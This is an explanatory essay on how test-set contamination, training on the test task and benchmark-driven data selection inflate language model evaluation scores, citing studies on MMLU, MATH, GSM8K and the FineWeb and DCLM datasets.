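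The models did even worse on the partners of WinoGrande sentences they had seen. A model that has memorised "trophy" as the answer for "too large" might well repeat it for "too small". The knowledge didn't carry over to another format either. When Wei and colleagues inserted WinoGrande into the training data as multiple-choice questions and tested it in the cloze formulation, inserting more copies lowered the score.

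They also trained models on reworded versions of MMLU questions, and these models couldn't answer the originals. Rewording therefore seems to remove much of the benefit of training on test questions as well as the evidence of it, at least when models this small see a modest number of questions in pretraining. So a developer can also test for memorisation by rewording the questions. A large drop in score on the new versions suggests that the model had learned the old wording, provided the new versions are no harder.

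Written answers are harder to memorise. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (2026), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, including EleutherAI researchers, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to their maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to about zero.

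A small change in the probability of one answer can raise a multiple-choice score, but to write out a solution, a model must get a long series of tokens right. One hundred copies of the MATH test set would make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest's, far more than a developer would include by accident. The same study found that an error in the harness's grading of MATH answers gave the benchmark's own reference solutions a score of only about 70%. Harness scores on that task from before 23 August 2025 may therefore be too low.

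A small amount of contamination can distort continuous scores, such as bits per byte on the correct answer, more than it distorts accuracy. With one copy of the test set in the training data, almost all of these models had a lower prediction error on the MATH solutions than the researchers' fitted curve estimated for clean training with unlimited compute. That estimate is extrapolated from tiny models and may be wrong, but one copy clearly improved the models' predictions while they still solved almost no problems.

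### Correcting a contaminated score

Removing flagged questions corrects a score only if the rest are equally difficult. If the hard questions were the ones that leaked, the remaining test is too easy. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately insert some test questions a known number of times. These questions show how a memorised question looks to a detector, which can then estimate the chance that the model has memorised any other question. One of their corrected scores is the average over all questions of

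m × c + (1 − m) × y

where m is the estimated probability that the question was in the training data, c is the estimated probability that the model would have answered it correctly anyway, and y is 1 if the model did answer correctly and 0 if it didn't. A question that is almost certainly clean counts as usual. For one that almost certainly leaked, the estimate replaces the model's answer.

The researchers tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models, using the clean model's score as the true score. Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate a simple detector. But the detectors ranked an inserted question as more suspicious than a new one only 52% to 56% of the time if it had appeared once, when guessing would give 50%. For questions with 64 or 256 copies, the figure was at least 97%. The method is therefore weakest on the light contamination that ordinary web data is likely to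 cause, and only a model's developer can use it.

### Training on the test task

A model can also prepare for a test without seeing any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, used the harness to test 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around the time when developers began to report adding instructions or question-and-answer text to pretraining data. To allow for differences in compute, they fitted the formula

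accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the chance level, C is the training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and α is how fast they then rise. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. They used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose remaining lead on each test was small and not statistically significant. Models moved an average of 4.8 places in the rankings on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved 21 places.

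Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models on the same material produced a gap like the one between old and new models, and fine-tuning all the older models removed it. In the second, the researchers changed the formulation of the questions. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had a large lead when the answers had letters but no significant lead in the cloze formulation. On MMLU, their lead disappeared in the cloze formulation. Leaked questions can't easily explain an advantage that depends on the letters.

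This may also be why StableLM2-1.6B can answer by letter and the larger Falcon-7B can't. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training data to more closely resemble question answering. OLMo-7B-0424 also had instruction data in its pretraining mix, and its gain on MMLU appeared almost entirely when it answered by letter.

These comparisons are at equal compute, so new small models may still be better than old ones of the same size, because developers now train small models for much longer. Llama 3 8B closely matches Llama 2 70B in these tests, after a similar amount of training compute. The newest models in the study date from 2024, and the gap may be larger or smaller for models from 2026.

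### Does it teach a real skill?

Defenders of exam-style training data can argue that people also learn through practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues largely agree. They call such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to runners training at high altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. But they object to comparing models that have had different amounts of it.

On MMLU, the newer models seem to have improved mostly at answering by letter, which is a real but narrow skill. If they knew more history or chemistry for the same compute, one would expect them to keep at least part of their lead in the cloze formulation. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at about the training compute of Pythia-6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions from other benchmarks, they did so at about that of Pythia-410M. Those questions contain too little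 text to teach MMLU's 57 subjects, so the practice must mainly have helped models use what they already knew.

The reply is more convincing for GSM8K. A model that can solve new problems after training on 600,000 worked ones has become better at that kind of mathematics. The disappearance of the gap shows that the newer models' advantage came from such training, but that advantage can still be useful. Schaeffer and colleagues offer some support for this. When they fine-tuned their models on MATH's training problems, prediction error on problems with new numbers fell in 14 of 17 cases, including for contaminated models. Part of the improvement could come from learning the style of the solutions, since these tiny models still had very little mathematical ability.

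If a model scores higher only because it was trained on material like the test, its lead matters little to someone who plans to fine-tune on similar material, because they can easily give a lower-scoring model the same training.

### Tuning models and choosing data by score

Developers can also train a model for a specific benchmark. Biderman and colleagues report that people fine-tuned models to match the format of the Open LLM Leaderboard, including the separator tokens in particular versions of the harness. A model tuned this way may lose its advantage when the prompt changes.

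Selecting training data by benchmark score is a less obvious way to raise scores, because the developer never trains on the benchmark's format or questions. Hugging Face built FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, by training small models on differently filtered versions and comparing their scores on tasks such as HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC. The DCLM project chose its filters in a similar way, with CORE as one of its measures. Qian and colleagues say that both projects had first chosen their tasks informally, based on how clearly the tasks separated small models. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 also used benchmark scores to choose their data mixtures.

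Choosing training data by its scores on particular tasks favours data that is better in general, but also data that happens to suit those tasks. Suppose a developer compares 20 datasets. Each has a general effect, which would show up on any reasonable test, and a specific effect, which shows up only on the tasks used for the choice. If both effects vary between datasets with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 2.6 points above the typical dataset. On average, half of that lead will be specific to the chosen tasks, so the lead on new tasks would be about 1.3 points. This happens even if the scores contain no noise.

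The same tasks are therefore a poorer check of the finished model. A high HellaSwag score for a model trained on FineWeb partly reflects the decision to keep pages that raise HellaSwag scores. The comparison is especially unfair to an older model such as Pythia, because nobody chose its training data this way.

The three problems can be hard to separate, as DCLM-baseline shows. Its developers chose it by benchmark score, and their filter used a popular fine-tuning dataset as its example of good text. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues count that dataset as a likely source of test-task material. DCLM-baseline also contains about a third of ARC's questions. Xu and colleagues attribute the high overlap to its size and to the selection of high-quality text from a decade of web crawls. A filter that keeps text resembling questions and answers could also have kept more exam pages, even if nobody intended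 it to.

L20-Edu-135M, a very small model trained mostly on FineWeb-Edu, may have gained higher scores from its training data without becoming better in general. Its large lead over OPT-125M is on ARC-Easy, one of FineWeb's selection tasks, and its large deficit is on LAMBADA, which was not used for selection. But the two models also differ in how long they trained, and an educational filter would help with science questions regardless of how its developers chose it.

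A developer can get a more independent check by setting some tasks aside at the start and using them only to test the finished model. These tasks have to differ in kind from those that guided the choice of data, because data that suits HellaSwag will probably suit a reworded HellaSwag too. Someone comparing released models therefore can't use much of the usual task set for this check, since FineWeb and DCLM used most of it to guide their choice of data.
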